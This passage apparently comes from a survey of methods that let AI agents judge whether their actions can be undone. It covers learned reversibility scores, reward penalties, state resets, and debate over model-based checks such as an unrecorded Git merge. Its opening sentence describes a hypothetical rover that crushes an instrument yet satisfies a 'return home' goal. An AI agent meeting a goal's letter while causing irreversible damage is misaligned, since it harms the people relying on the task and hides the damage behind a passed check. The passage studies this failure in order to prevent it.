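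These methods still need a partial model, such as the rule that the rover can't climb slopes steeper than 5 degrees. "Home" in the Mars simulation is only a location, so a rover that crushes an instrument and then drives home meets the requirement.

### Learning reversibility from experience

One can also try to learn which actions are reversible from observations. In *There Is No Turning Back*, Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021) train a neural network to guess which of two observations came first. If two events always occur in the same order, something irreversible probably happens between them.

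For an action that leads from state A to state B, the score is the share of recorded pairs in which B came before A. A score near 0.5 suggests that the action is reversible, and a score near 0 suggests that it isn't. Suppose an agent repeatedly deletes and restores a backed-up file, so that its record alternates between A (with the file) and B (without it). With ten visits to each, B comes first in 45 of the 100 pairs, so the score is 0.45. If the agent deletes the file once and never restores it, the score is 0, even though the backup makes the deletion just as reversible. Unlike the planning definitions, which depend only on what is possible, the score therefore depends on how the observed agent behaves.

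Grinsztajn and colleagues used the score either to penalize actions during learning or to block them. In a task where an agent balances a pole on a cart, blocking low-scoring actions kept the pole from falling. In another, the agent reached its goal without walking on grass, which would have spoiled it. The method also helped in Sokoban. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) trains a similar classifier and uses it to decide when an agent should ask a person to intervene.

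*Learning to Undo* (Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal, 2025) criticizes the 2021 method for depending on the agent's own behavior, looking only a short time ahead, using one threshold for all actions and offering no way to undo a mistake. Its program instead records how often the agent returns to a state within *K* steps of each action. The program uses this frequency as an estimate, Φ, of the probability of returning, and subtracts λ(1 − Φ) from the reward, where λ sets the size of the penalty. If an action turns out much worse than expected, the program also puts the agent back in the previous state.

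Compared with ordinary learning, this reduced falls by more than 99.8 percent in CliffWalking, where an agent walks along a cliff, and illegal actions by at least 99.9 percent in Taxi, where it carries passengers. Most of the improvement came from returning the agent to its previous state. A simulator can always do that, but outside a simulator, a reversibility check has to determine whether anyone can restore that state.

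The test tasks also don't represent permanent damage well. In the standard version of CliffWalking, a fall returns the agent to the start, and an illegal pick-up in Taxi changes only the score, so neither is irreversible in the planning sense.

### The test and the model

Morak and colleagues write in their 2026 paper that reversibility "implies a certain level of safety". They suggest using it in cybersecurity to repair the effects of attacks and to assess how risky an action is. Daum and colleagues add that checking reversibility is often practical, because typical actions change only a few facts. Kang and colleagues prefer checking whether an inverse exists to asking a language model whether a call is safe, because people can inspect the reasons for the check's result.

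Other researchers give more attention to the difficulty of getting a model. Google Research's *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, an article about the 2021 method, points out that judging reversibility requires knowing how the environment behaves, which standard reinforcement-learning agents don't. Written knowledge can also be wrong, as Kang and colleagues acknowledge about their own rules, and Waghmare and Sufi warn that it can become outdated when the tools change.

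Both positions can be right. If a harmful action passes a sound test, the mistake must lie in the model or in the choice of what to protect, and people can check those assumptions one by one. Waghmare and Sufi want each claim that an action can be undone to state what the action affects, what the agent has saved, which permissions it has, how it would undo the action and when that would work. A planner can work out some of these conditions, but only from the facts in its model. If the model left out the record of an unfinished Git merge, a planner would classify the commit as reversible, even though the undo command doesn't restore that record. Waghmare and Sufi discovered this problem by running the command.
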